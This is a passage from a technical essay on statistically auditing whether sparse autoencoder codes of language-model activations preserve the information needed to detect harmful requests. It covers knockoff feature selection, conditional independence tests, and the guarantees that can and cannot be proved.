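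Suppose two features each have variance 1 within both groups and a correlation of 0.5. Their averages are (0, 0) for harmless requests and (2, 0) for harmful ones. The second feature has the same average in both groups, so it would come last in the ranking. If the features are normally distributed, though, the sufficient direction is Fisher's:

Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) ∝ (2, −1)

As in the earlier example with two correlated numbers, subtracting part of the second feature cancels some of the noise in the first. If half the requests are harmful, the lowest possible error is about 12.4 percent with both features and 15.9 percent with the first alone. If the correlation were 0.9, the lowest possible error would be 1.1 percent with both features and still 15.9 percent with the first alone.

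If the harmful averages are instead (2, 1), the sufficient direction becomes (1, 0), so the second feature is useless even though its averages differ. The ranking would place the second feature higher in the case where it doesn't help.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more extreme example. Independent coin flips determine whether each of two features is on, and the answer is yes when exactly one is on. Each feature alone is unrelated to the answer, but together they determine it. A linear probe couldn't use this pair either, so whether omitting them matters depends on the class of predictors.

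One of the comparison methods in Taddy's experiments is close to this ranking. It weighted each phrase by its covariance with the target, which for a yes/no target is proportional to the difference in averages. Its typical error in predicting George W. Bush's share of the vote among each member's constituents was 15.9 percentage points. Guessing the overall average every time gave an error of 13.4 points, and Taddy's inverse regression gave about 10.8.

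### Knockoffs

A better test asks whether a feature adds anything to the others. Candès and colleagues call feature j null if

Y ⊥ Z_j | all the other features

Their method, model-X knockoffs, looks for features that are not null while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the selected features that are in fact null. It works as follows:

1. Make a fake copy (a "knockoff") of every feature without looking at Y. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
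2. Fit one model to the features and copies together, and let W_j be the importance of feature j minus the importance of its copy.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (the number with W_j ≥ t) is at most the target rate q.
4. Select the features with W_j ≥ t.

A null feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of features that score far below their copies is therefore an estimate of how many null features score equally far above theirs.

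Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The task was to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, using 4,096 labelled sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, drew copies from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances, and measured importance by coefficient size in a penalised logistic regression. At a target rate of 10 percent, the procedure selected 129 features. The classifier was 77.4 percent accurate on the sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not.

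The accuracy figure is weak evidence for the list of selected features. Enkhbayar says in one place that the classifier uses only those features, and in another that it uses all 512 features and their copies. Neither description comes with an accuracy on new sentences. An unpenalised least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs, fitted to 4,096 examples, would get about 72 percent of those examples right even if their labels were random. With 129 inputs chosen in advance, it would get about 57 percent right.

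Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. Some of this separation is automatic because W determined the selection. Selecting the top quarter of values from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

### The normal stand-in

The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic. One selected feature is active on only 5.2 percent of sentences, while a copy drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The feature and its copy are therefore easy to tell apart, but the method requires them to be interchangeable.

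It is unclear how much this matters. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate rises by a limited amount when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. If their measure of the mismatch stays below 0.5 for every null feature, the rate is at most about 16.5 percent when the target is 10 percent. But the theorem assumes that features and their copies can take the same values, and a normally distributed copy of a mostly-zero feature violates that assumption.

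Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, are more encouraging. They prove that normal copies can control the false discovery rate in large samples of non-normal data if the importance scores use only averages and covariances. In a test on HIV mutations, which are categorical, the rate was near or below the target in almost all cases. The proof does not cover Enkhbayar's logistic regression, whose coefficients depend on more than averages and covariances.

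Simulations give mixed results. In one case with sparse variables in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), copies of this kind failed to control the rate. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls the procedure "remarkably robust" to errors in the assumed distribution, but its copies came from a mixture of normal distributions, which can fit more shapes than the single one Enkhbayar used. On simulated counts of gut bacteria, *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) found that normal copies kept false discoveries low but missed more relevant features than a more flexible method did.

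*Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds better copies from a distribution for counts with many zeros, which could be adapted to features. An auditor can also test the copies with a check that Candès and colleagues proposed. The auditor takes real codes, invents labels that depend on a few known features, runs the whole procedure and counts the false discoveries. Repeating this many times would show whether a 10 percent target produces a false discovery rate of about 10 percent on codes of that kind.

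### Omissions

Even a perfect guarantee on the false discovery rate would not make the list sufficient, because sufficiency depends on what the list leaves out, and that rate measures only the share of listed features that don't belong. An empty list, for example, has a false discovery rate of zero but contains no information about Y.

This undermines Enkhbayar's conclusion about the rejected features. About 13 of the 129 selected features may be null, but the procedure sets no limit on how many of the 383 rejected ones are relevant. A feature with a real but weak effect can easily fall below the threshold, and more data might lead the procedure to select it.

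The activity filter removed 32,256 features, over 98 percent of the dictionary, before any test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features. Of the ten features with the highest W, the least active had an average value of 0.098. A feature active on only one sentence in 1,000 would need a value of 98 there to match that average. This may not matter much for film reviews, where sentiment words are common, but the filter could remove the features an auditor needs when the audit concerns a rare kind of harmful request.

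An auditor can check the list for omissions by fitting one probe to the list and another to the whole code, then measuring the sufficiency gap on new examples. The auditor needs to choose the list using separate data, because a list tuned to the test examples will look more complete than it is.

### Several lists can be equally good

The smallest sufficient list, which statisticians call a Markov blanket, is unique for almost all distributions. Exceptions can arise when some features determine others. If two features are always equal, for example, either can replace the other. Candès and colleagues regard such exceptions as pathological and give a subtler one, in which Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normal, Z₃ = Z₁ − Z₂, and Y depends only on Z₁ + Z₂. Any two of the three features determine that sum, so there are three smallest lists.

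All three features are also null by the definition above, because each can be computed from the other two. A knockoff procedure that selected any of them would make a false discovery, even though dropping all three would lose all the information they carry. Adding a little noise to Z₃ makes the answer unique in theory, since Z₁ and Z₂ are then relevant and Z₃ is null. With very little noise, though, no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference.

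A dictionary's design can produce such cases. A TopK encoder activates exactly K features per token, provided that the K largest values are all positive, so whether any one feature is active follows from how many of the others are. If a target depends only on which features are active, every feature is null, no matter how informative the code is as a whole.

Duplicate features also weaken the test for other features. Enkhbayar's recipe uses a single number, s, to control how much every copy differs from its original, and s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Two identical features among the 512 would reduce s to 0.004. A feature with variance 1 would then have a correlation of 0.996 with its copy, so the procedure would have great difficulty telling them apart.

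Two auditors could therefore publish different lists for the same model and both be right. A feature's absence from a list is also not evidence that the model lacks the concept. Auditors can reduce the problem by grouping features that closely track one another and selecting whole groups, but they need to form the groups before running the test. Candès and colleagues warn, using an example from genetics, that testing individual variables and then interpreting the results as regions changes what the false discovery rate means. If ten selected features all track one real concept and another two are false, then 2 of the 12 features are false, but 2 of the 3 concepts are.

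## Testing whether the activations add anything to the code

Unlike the containment check, a statistical test can compare the code with the activation directly, without a set of directions estimated beforehand. The hypothesis under test, known as the null hypothesis, is sufficiency itself:

Y ⊥ X | Z

or, equivalently, Y ⊥ e | Z. The same tests can compare a short list of features with the whole code.

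A test computes a statistic from labelled examples and rejects the null hypothesis if the result would be very unlikely with a sufficient code. By convention, the auditor sets the cut-off so that a sufficient code fails at most 5 percent of the time. The test's power is its chance of rejecting an insufficient code. Power matters most to an auditor who hopes to rely on the code, because an insufficient code will often pass a test with low power.

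Harmful requests can make up half of the labelled examples even if they are rare in practice, by Cook's statement (i). But the examples should be independent, so 500 tokens from one reply should not count as 500 examples.

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) prove that no test of this hypothesis works without assumptions. The tests below differ mainly in their assumptions.

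### Comparing predictors with and without the activation

The most direct test is a nested comparison, which puts a confidence interval around the conditional probing score:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set.
2. On the training set, fit one predictor to Z and another to Z and X together.
3. For each held-out example, subtract the second predictor's loss from the first's. Call the difference d.
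4. Report the average of d, plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error.

If the whole interval is above zero, X adds something to the code. The comparison can detect any kind of loss that the predictors can learn, and it estimates the sufficiency gap in the same units as the margin δ.

The following example gives a sense of the sample sizes involved. Let

Y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent and standard normal, and suppose the code keeps only x₁. The lowest possible squared error is 1.01 from the code and 1.00 from the activation, and in log loss the gap is about 0.005 nats. With perfect predictors, d has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The average is therefore about one standard error above zero with 400 held-out examples, and two with 1,600.

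Fitting 2,048 useless weights by least squares to 20,000 examples raises the squared error on new examples by about 0.11, which is 11 times the gain available here, so the comparison would suggest that the activation makes predictions worse. Penalizing the weights reduces this problem, but an interval that includes zero can still result from a badly fitted probe rather than a sufficient code.

The interval also becomes unreliable when the code is sufficient. Two good predictors then give almost identical answers, so d and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio may not follow a normal distribution. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier tests that avoid this by computing the two losses on separate examples. The noise common to both losses then no longer cancels, so in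 the example above, reaching two standard errors would take about 320,000 held-out examples instead of 1,600.

### Testing the error's coordinates

Cook (2004), in *Testing Predictor Contributions in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, used SIR to test whether a chosen group of inputs contributes to a prediction. To apply this marginal coordinate test to a dictionary, the auditor stacks the code and the error into one long vector, V = (Z, e), and tests the coordinates that belong to e:

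1. Sort the examples into groups by Y and average V within each group.
2. For each group y, compute ν_y = Σ⁻¹(V̄_y − V̄), where V̄_y is the group's average, V̄ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of V.
3. Take the part of ν_y that belongs to e, call it a_y, and compute T = n Σ_y f_y a_yᵀC⁻¹a_y. Here n is the number of examples, f_y is the group's share of them, and C is the block of Σ⁻¹ that belongs to e.
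4. Compare T with a weighted sum of chi-squared variables (squares of independent standard normals), using weights estimated from the data.

Under the linearity condition, every ν_y lies in the central subspace, so if the code is sufficient, a_y is zero apart from sampling error. A large T is therefore evidence that the code has lost information about Y. For a yes/no target, the test amounts to checking whether e has a nonzero coefficient in a linear regression of Y on Z and e.

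The linearity condition must now hold for V, which includes the code. Cook points out that one-to-one transformations of the inputs can make the condition more plausible. They help little with a feature that is zero on 199 of 200 tokens, because they send all the zeros to a single value. Violations can cause false rejections. In the earlier weapons example, SIR gave weight to a military-history feature that added nothing. If a coordinate of e behaved like that feature, the test would reject a sufficient code once the sample was large enough.

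The test can also miss a loss. It covers only the directions that SIR can find, so it has no power if the target depends on the size of a coordinate of e but not its sign.

Inverting Σ also requires more than 18,000 labelled examples when there are 16,000 features and 2,048 error coordinates, and the auditor has to drop any feature that is never active in those examples. Cook's simulations are weak evidence about how the test behaves at this scale, because they used only five normally distributed inputs. They gave roughly the intended rate of false rejections at 100 and 200 examples, though the general version of the test tended to reject slightly too often.

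### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters replace the linearity condition with a requirement that two regressions predict well. Their test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), is easiest to describe for one number x taken from the activation, such as a coordinate of e:

1. Predict x from Z with any regression method, and keep the residual (the actual value minus the prediction).
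2. Predict Y from Z and keep that residual too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each example to get R.
4. Compute T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R), and reject if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the code is sufficient, the errors in predicting x from the code are uncorrelated with the errors in predicting Y from it, so R averages zero and T is approximately standard normal.

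In the running example, the code contains x₁ and the auditor tests x₂. The best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is zero, so its residual is x₂ itself. The best prediction of Y is x₁, which leaves 0.1x₂ + noise. The product is

R = 0.1x₂² + x₂ × noise

Its average is 0.1, because x₂² averages 1 and the other term averages zero. Its variance is 0.02 + 1, so its standard deviation is about 1.01. The expected statistic is therefore about 0.1√n / 1.01, which is 1.98 with 400 examples and 3.96 with 1,600. The test detects the loss about half the time with 400 examples and about 98 percent of the time with 1,600.

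The regressions do not have to be very accurate. For T to be approximately normal, the product of their mean squared errors mainly needs to shrink faster than 1/n. Suppose n is 1,600 and the predictions of Y have a mean squared error of 0.05, measured from the best possible predictions. If the error for x is 0.0125, bias could shift T by up to about one standard error. If it is 0.0001, the shift is less than a tenth of a standard error. Predicting x from the code requires no labels, so the auditor can use ordinary activations to make that regression very accurate, which allows the prediction of Y to be less accurate.

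Dividing by the standard deviation of R also prevents a kind of false alarm. If some requests have both more variable activations and more uncertain labels, the sizes of the two residuals rise and fall together even when the code is sufficient. Shah and Peters show that a test for any dependence between the residuals would then wrongly reject sufficiency, while the GCM tests only their covariance.

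An activation has 2,048 coordinates, so the auditor can compute T for each one and take the largest absolute value. The cut-off must then be higher, because the largest of many values is more likely to be large by chance than a single value is. Shah and Peters find the cut-off by simulating correlated normal variables. For 2,048 independent coordinates it is about 4.2, so detecting x₂ half the time would take about 1,800 examples instead of 400.

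Taking the maximum works best if the loss is concentrated in a few coordinates, but superposition makes this unlikely. If the 0.1 effect belonged to a direction spread evenly over all 2,048 coordinates, each coordinate's expected statistic would be only about 0.09 with 1,600 examples. A better test would use the projection of e onto one promising direction estimated on separate data.

The GCM cannot detect some losses, whatever the sample. For example, if Y = x₂² + noise, large positive and large negative values of x₂ both raise Y, so the products of the residuals cancel. A coordinate's effects could also cancel if it raises the risk of harm when a weapons feature is active and lowers it equally at other times.

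### The projected covariance measure

Lundborg and colleagues solve this problem by first learning which function of the activation to test. Their projected covariance measure (PCM) has four main steps:

1. Split the labelled examples in half. On the first half, fit a flexible predictor of Y from X and Z.
2. Still on the first half, predict that predictor's output from Z alone and subtract. The result, h, estimates what the activation adds to the prediction. The auditor can also divide h by an estimate of how noisy Y is for each example, which improves power.
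3. On the second half, apply the GCM with h in place of x.
4. Reject if T is above 1.645. Only large positive values count, because h should rise with Y if the activation adds anything.

In the example Y = x₂² + noise, a good learner would find h ≈ x₂² − 1. Both residuals would then contain x₂² − 1, and the expected statistic would be about 2.6 with only 100 examples in the second half.

T avoids the trouble that arises in the nested comparison when the code is sufficient. The true h is then zero, but rescaling h changes the numerator and denominator of T equally, so its size cancels. Lundborg and colleagues prove that T is still approximately standard normal in this case, under conditions on the accuracy of the regressions. They also show that in a linear model, the smallest gap in squared error that the PCM can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For nested comparisons with separate held-out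 sets, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The PCM tests only whether X changes the average of Y. As Lundborg and colleagues note, this limitation doesn't matter for a yes/no target, because the average is then the probability of a yes. With a severity score, though, the PCM would miss information about how uncertain the severity is.

The main drawback of splitting is that it leaves fewer labeled examples for the test. In the running example, 800 of the 1,600 remain, and power falls from about 98 to about 88 percent. With 2,048 coordinates, 800 examples may also be too few to learn a useful h. Different random splits can lead to different conclusions, so the recommended version averages T over several splits. This version tends to reject less often than the stated level allows.

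### The conditional randomisation test

As noted earlier, random activations that share a sufficient code are as closely related to Y as the real ones. Candès and colleagues built the conditional randomisation test on this idea:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well X helps to predict Y, and compute it for the real data.
2. For each labelled example, draw a substitute activation from the distribution of X given Z, without looking at Y. Leave Y and Z as they are.
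3. Compute the statistic for the substitutes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and compute

p = (1 + number of repeats that match or beat the real data) / (K + 1)

5. Reject if p is at most 0.05.

If the code is sufficient, the real activations and the K sets of substitutes are all draws from the same distribution. The real statistic is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it lands in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any sample size, statistic and relationship between X and Y. A badly fitted probe reduces the test's power but does not cause false rejections.

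Refitting a large probe for every repeat would be slow, so an auditor can instead fit one probe on separate labelled data and compute its loss on the real activations and on each set of substitutes. Candès and colleagues warn that the test takes a great deal of computation when it has to run on thousands of variables separately, but an auditor can treat the whole activation as a single variable.

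The hard part is knowing the distribution of the activations X given the code Z. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes the general tradeoff of assuming as much as necessary about the inputs and as little as possible about how the label Y depends on them. This suits language models well because, although labels for harmful intent may number in the hundreds, anyone with the model can run ordinary text through it and collect millions of pairs of activations and codes.

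Those pairs can come from traffic in which harmful requests are rare, because if the code is sufficient, the proportion of harmful requests does not affect the distribution of X given Z. The sampler may still be poor for codes that appear almost only in harmful requests, since few of its training pairs contain them.

*Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits the sampler to unlabelled data in this way. The sampler is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, and it takes Z as an extra input. In one simulation, the middle of the estimated distribution had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.88 for a method that reuses the values of similar examples and about 2.6 for two older kinds of generative network. The method also handled a Z that mixed continuous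 and two-valued variables, which matters for codes because each feature is either off or on at some strength. But in these simulations X was a single number and Z contained at most 20 numbers.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the sampler's error shrinks with the number N of unlabelled examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error scales as N^(−s/(d_X + d_Z + 2s)), where d_X and d_Z are the lengths of X and Z, and s measures the smoothness of the distribution. With lengths of 2,048 and 16,000 and a smoothness of 2, the exponent is about −0.0001, so the guarantee is useless at this scale because halving the error would take more than 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as much data. A sampler could do much better in practice if activations have a simpler structure than the theorem assumes. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) uses a related sampler and also bounds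 the rate of false rejections in large samples.

Small errors in the sampler can add up over the labelled examples. Total variation distance measures these errors as the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the correct distribution assign to any event. If this distance averages t per example, the false-rejection rate over n examples can rise by at most n × t. With 1,000 examples, t must be at most 0.00005 to keep the possible rise within five percentage points. The actual rise may be much smaller, but the auditor cannot assume this.

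With a perfect sampler, the test would never reject, because an exact code almost always identifies the prompt and the substitutes would be identical to the real data. A trained sampler avoids this by treating similar codes alike, so the test's result depends partly on how finely the sampler distinguishes between codes.

### Generative models of activations

Generative models of activations already exist at a useful scale. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models trained on one billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer of Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The activations came from running the Llama models on ordinary web pages, which needed no labels. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 graphics processor.

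The Fréchet distance measures how much two sets of vectors differ in their averages and covariances. For the smaller Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for generated activations and 1.99 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions, even though the reconstructions were made from real activations. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. For the larger model, generated activations were closer than reconstructions by a smaller margin, at 5.93 and 6.91, and two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart.

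The randomisation test needs realistic activations that have a given code. Luo and colleagues' model generates realistic activations but takes no code as input. Drawing samples until one matched the code would be impractical, because about 80 feature values would have to agree. The Fréchet distance is also a weak check for this purpose, since two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still differ in ways a probe can detect. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to protein language models, also without codes.

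Such models can accept extra inputs. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to generate activations that match a written description, such as "Be helpful". *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used a model's activations on a prompt to predict the distribution of its average activation over the answer. Replacing the description or the prompt activations with a code looks technically feasible, but none of these projects did so.

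He and Jiralerspong's results also suggest that it is hard to match the spread of real activations. The activations generated by their flow model (a close relative of a diffusion model) varied 1.3 times as much as real ones on prompts like those used in training, and more than 1.8 times as much on two other sets of prompts. Errors of this size could make a randomisation test unreliable. In the running example, if the statistic is the absolute covariance between x₂ and the residual of Y, and the substitutes have 1.86 times the correct variance, the effective cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.67, and power with 400 examples falls from about one half to one quarter. If the statistic is the loss of a fitted probe, the error can instead make the test reject sufficiency too often, because the probe may do worse on substitutes that vary too much even when the code is sufficient.

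### Choosing a test

The table treats the generalised and projected covariance measures separately because they detect different losses.

| Test | Main assumption | Cost | Losses it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested comparison | The probes are well fitted, and the interval is reliable near zero | Two probes | Any loss the probes can learn |
| Marginal coordinate test | The linearity condition holds for code and error together | One very large covariance matrix, and more labels than inputs | Losses that shift the group averages |
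| Generalised covariance measure | Regressions on the code predict both X and Y well | One regression for Y and one for each coordinate tested | Losses that leave the residuals correlated on average |
| Projected covariance measure | Regressions on the code predict Y and the learned function well | A few regressions, and half the labels | Any change in the average of Y that the learner finds |
| Conditional randomisation test | The sampler matches the distribution of X given Z | A generative model, then many sets of substitutes | Whatever the chosen statistic responds to |

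For a yes/no target and a few thousand labels, the projected covariance measure is currently probably the best choice. It handles curved relationships and interactions, and doesn't need a generative model. If an earlier probe has suggested a particular direction in e, the generalised covariance measure is simpler and can use every label not used to fit that probe. The marginal coordinate test is hard to recommend for whole codes. The conditional randomisation test could become the strongest option when labels are scarce, but only if someone builds a sampler that takes codes as input and shows that it is accurate on the kind of requests being audited.

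A nested comparison is worth reporting alongside whichever test the auditor uses. With 1,600 examples, the generalised covariance measure would nearly always reject the code in the running example, although the code raises the squared error by only 1 percent. An operator who can tolerate that increase has no reason to give up the code.

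## What can be proved and under which assumptions

A test can produce evidence that a code has lost information, but an auditor who wants to rely on the code needs a guarantee that it has lost little. Each existing guarantee of this kind depends on an assumption or covers only certain predictors.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose an auditor wants a test that wrongly rejects a sufficient code at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of activations, codes and answers. Shah and Peters proved that if the code Z is continuous, any such test also rejects each insufficient code at most 5 percent of the time, at every sample size. The test is therefore no better at detecting insufficient codes than rejecting one code in 20 at random.

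The proof turns an insufficient code into a sufficient one without visibly changing the data. Suppose a test rejects some insufficient code 30 percent of the time. Then:

1. Round each activation X to a finite number of binary digits.
2. Write those digits at the far end of the binary expansion of Z, in place of the digits already there.
3. Add noise to all the variables, small enough that the hidden digits stay readable.

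The altered Z determines the rounded X, and the rest of X is noise, so X adds no information about Y beyond what Z gives, and the altered code is sufficient. But every number has changed only slightly, so the test still rejects about 30 percent of the time, which exceeds the 5 percent limit. Some tests might react even to such small changes, so Shah and Peters consider many possible places to hide the rounded X in Z and show that for at least one of them the test still rejects too often.

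*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two measurements that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third number. The third number fully explains the relationship between them, but they look strongly related to anyone who doesn't know to check that digit. The paper argues that popular tests reject too often in practice because they estimate averages given Z inaccurately, not because of hidden digits. When those averages are known, a valid test with real power is possible.

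Information hidden in a code's fine digits is more plausible for language models than for most data. As argued earlier, the exact feature values almost always identify the prompt, so the fine digits contain what the coarse digits leave out.

The theorem still applies when the target is yes/no, because the difficulty comes from Z being continuous. If Z takes only a few values, the auditor can test for dependence between X and Y separately at each one. For example, a reviewer who notes only whether each of five features is on or off has 32 possible patterns, and can run a valid test with enough examples of each. With thousands of features, almost no pattern occurs twice, so there are too few examples of each to run this test.

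The encoder computes Z from X. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, notes that the usual argument for the theorem does not apply directly to such a Z, but does apply when Z keeps some coordinates of X and drops the rest. A change of axes extends this to linear projections, which a sparse encoder computes while the same features stay active.

Many standard tests guarantee only that for each sufficient case, the false-rejection rate eventually falls to 5 percent, with no limit on how much data this takes. Sutherland also proved that no test with this weaker guarantee eventually detects every insufficient case. But Sutherland constructed one that detects every departure from sufficiency above a size chosen in advance, again with no limit on how much data it may need.

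### Smoothness

Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, make testing possible by assuming that similar codes come with similar activations and similar answers. When Z is a single number between 0 and 1, a sufficient code must satisfy

‖p(Y|z) − p(Y|z′)‖₁ ≤ L·|z − z′|

and the same inequality with X in place of Y. The left-hand side adds up the absolute differences in probability, and L is a constant. For insufficient codes, they impose a similar condition on X and Y jointly.

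This assumption rules out information hidden in a code's small digits. In the toy example, two requests had codes of 4.997 and 4.983, and only one was harmful. The codes differ by 0.014 and the distance between a certain yes and a certain no is 2, so L would have to be at least 2/0.014, or about 143. An auditor who assumes a much smaller L is assuming that such cases do not occur.

The test divides Z into bins, measures the dependence between X and Y within each bin, and adds up the results. If X and Y each take a fixed number of values, the smallest departure from sufficiency that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of examples. Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as many examples.

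That rate applies when Z is a single number. Splitting each of 80 features into just two bins would give 2⁸⁰ bins, or about 10²⁴. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists other assumptions that make testing possible, including a known parametric model, restrictions on the shape of the distribution, and a known or accurately estimated distribution of X given Z. The conditional randomisation test relies on the last assumption.

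If we restrict the class of predictors, a finite sample can also support the claim that the activation adds little beyond the features for those predictors. For example, a logistic regression with moderate weights cannot exploit differences in the tenth decimal place of a feature value.

### Claiming that a gap is small

If a test fails to reject sufficiency, the code may be sufficient, or the test may have had too little data. An auditor who wants to rely on the code should therefore try to reject the hypothesis that the gap is at least some margin δ. This is an equivalence test. A simple version computes a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the gap and accepts the code if the bound is below δ.

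Suppose one probe uses the code and another uses both the code and the activation. In every 1,000 held-out requests, only the code probe is wrong on 12 and only the joint probe is wrong on 8. The measured gap is 0.4 percentage points, and the auditor's margin is one point. The table shows how the conclusions change with sample size, using the normal approximation.

| Held-out requests | Upper bound on the gap | Test of exact sufficiency | Gap below one point? |
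|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.14 points | Does not reject | Not established |
| 4,000 | 0.77 points | Does not reject | Established |
| 10,000 | 0.63 points | Rejects | Established |

The usual test detects no gap with 1,000 requests, although the gap could still exceed the margin. With 10,000, it rejects a code that is good enough for the audit.

The bound applies to the two fitted probes, which may not be the best in their class. A badly fitted joint probe can hide a real gain from the activation, so a claim about a whole class of predictors also needs an argument that the fitted joint probe is close to the best one. Without that argument, the auditor can claim only that the activation adds little under a stated training procedure. It would help to let someone who doubts the code choose and train the joint probe.

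The choice of loss also matters, because a code that loses nothing at one cut-off can lose a lot at another. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) shows that a zero gap implies exact sufficiency for log loss, but not for every loss.

An auditor who does not know which decisions people will make from the code can rearrange the earlier error bound from Györfi and colleagues. If losses range from 0 to c, no decision loses more than δ on average provided that

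I(X;Y|Z) ≤ 2δ²/c²

For a margin of one percentage point in the error rate, the information gap must be at most 0.0002 nats.

### When the code already predicts well

The simplest guarantee needs no probe on the activation. If a probe on Z has an error rate of r, the activation can improve on it by at most r, because no error rate is below zero:

sufficiency gap ≤ r − 0 = r

The bound holds for every class of predictors that contains the probe, including the class of all functions. For example, if a probe on the code misclassifies 1.2 percent of requests, even a perfect predictor using the activation would be only 1.2 percentage points more accurate.

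The auditor has to estimate r from a sample. With 12 errors in 1,000 independent held-out requests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on r is about 1.9 percent, so the gap is at most about 1.9 points at that confidence level. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out this argument, because the theorem concerns proofs that a code has lost information, and this argument shows that the code can have lost only a little.

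The guarantee is weak when the probe makes many errors. Suppose it is wrong on 20 percent of requests. The labels may be unpredictable, in which case the activation adds nothing, or some complicated function of the activation may predict them perfectly. If predictors are unrestricted, the auditor cannot rule out such a function from data alone, because labels that depend on the far digits of X can look random. To get a bound below 20 points, the auditor needs to limit the predictors or know something about the noise in the labels.

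### When the probe is fixed and linear

Some audits already use a linear probe on the activation, with weights w and offset b, and the auditor wants to know whether the code can reproduce its decisions. Since X = X̂ + e,

w·X + b = (w·X̂ + b) + w·e

The original score minus the reconstruction's score is exactly w·e. If the original score is more than |w·e| from the cut-off, both scores give the same decision.

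The toy activation (3.4, 3.7) has the reconstruction (3, 4) and the error e = (0.4, −0.3). Suppose a probe with weights (1, 1) and no offset flags scores above 6.5. The activation scores 7.1 and the reconstruction 7.0, so the probe flags both. The activation's score is 0.6 above the cut-off, and using the reconstruction lowers it by only 0.1. A second probe, with weights (1, −1) and no offset, flags scores above −0.5. The activation scores −0.3 and the reconstruction −1, so this probe flags only the activation. The error e is the same, but it now lowers the score by 0.7, which is more than the activation's 0.2 margin above the cut-off.

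The length of e gives a cruder bound, since |w·e| is at most ‖w‖·‖e‖. In high dimensions this bound is usually very loose. If e pointed in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, |w·e| would typically be about 45 times smaller than the bound.

This guarantee holds for any distribution of requests. The encoder has to read X anyway, so the auditor can compute w·e for each request as it arrives and use the original probe's decision whenever w·e is large enough to change the decision.

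It also shows how much of a decision the features explain. The score from the reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by w·d_j, where d_j is the feature's direction. In the earlier example, a probe flagged a chemistry question with a probability of 0.93, or log-odds of 2.59. If w·e is 0.3, the features and the constant account for the other 2.29, which alone would give a probability of about 0.91. A reviewer can then see that the unexplained part did not decide the case.

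The code can also reproduce the probe's mistakes. The guarantee covers only that probe, and a different probe might extract information from e that this one does not use.

### When the auditor assumes a model of the activations

Sufficiency can also follow from a model of X given Y, as it did earlier for two normal groups with the same covariance. Cook derives reductions from such models. Suppose that for each answer y, the activations are normally distributed with mean m + Γν_y and variance σ² in every direction, with no correlations. The columns of Γ are a few fixed directions, and ν_y gives the position of the mean along them. The squared terms in X cancel when we compare any two answers, so the probability of each answer depends on X only through ΓᵀX. Any code from which the auditor can compute ΓᵀX is therefore sufficient, and the auditor doesn't need to test this.

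If the assumed model is wrong, the conclusion can be false. In the earlier example of two numbers with a correlation of 0.8, only the average of x₁ differed between the answers. Under a model with no correlations, x₁ alone would be sufficient, but adding x₂ actually raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. An auditor who makes this kind of argument needs to check the covariance as well as the averages.

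Cook notes that some people took the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong" to imply that only the full data are sufficient. By that reasoning, an auditor would need to keep the activation, or store e with the code, which preserves the same information for later audits even if nobody can read it.

### Rare targets

When the target is rare, a small error rate r proves little, since a probe that labels every request harmless also has a very low error rate. The auditor needs to bound the miss rate among harmful requests at a fixed false-alarm rate.

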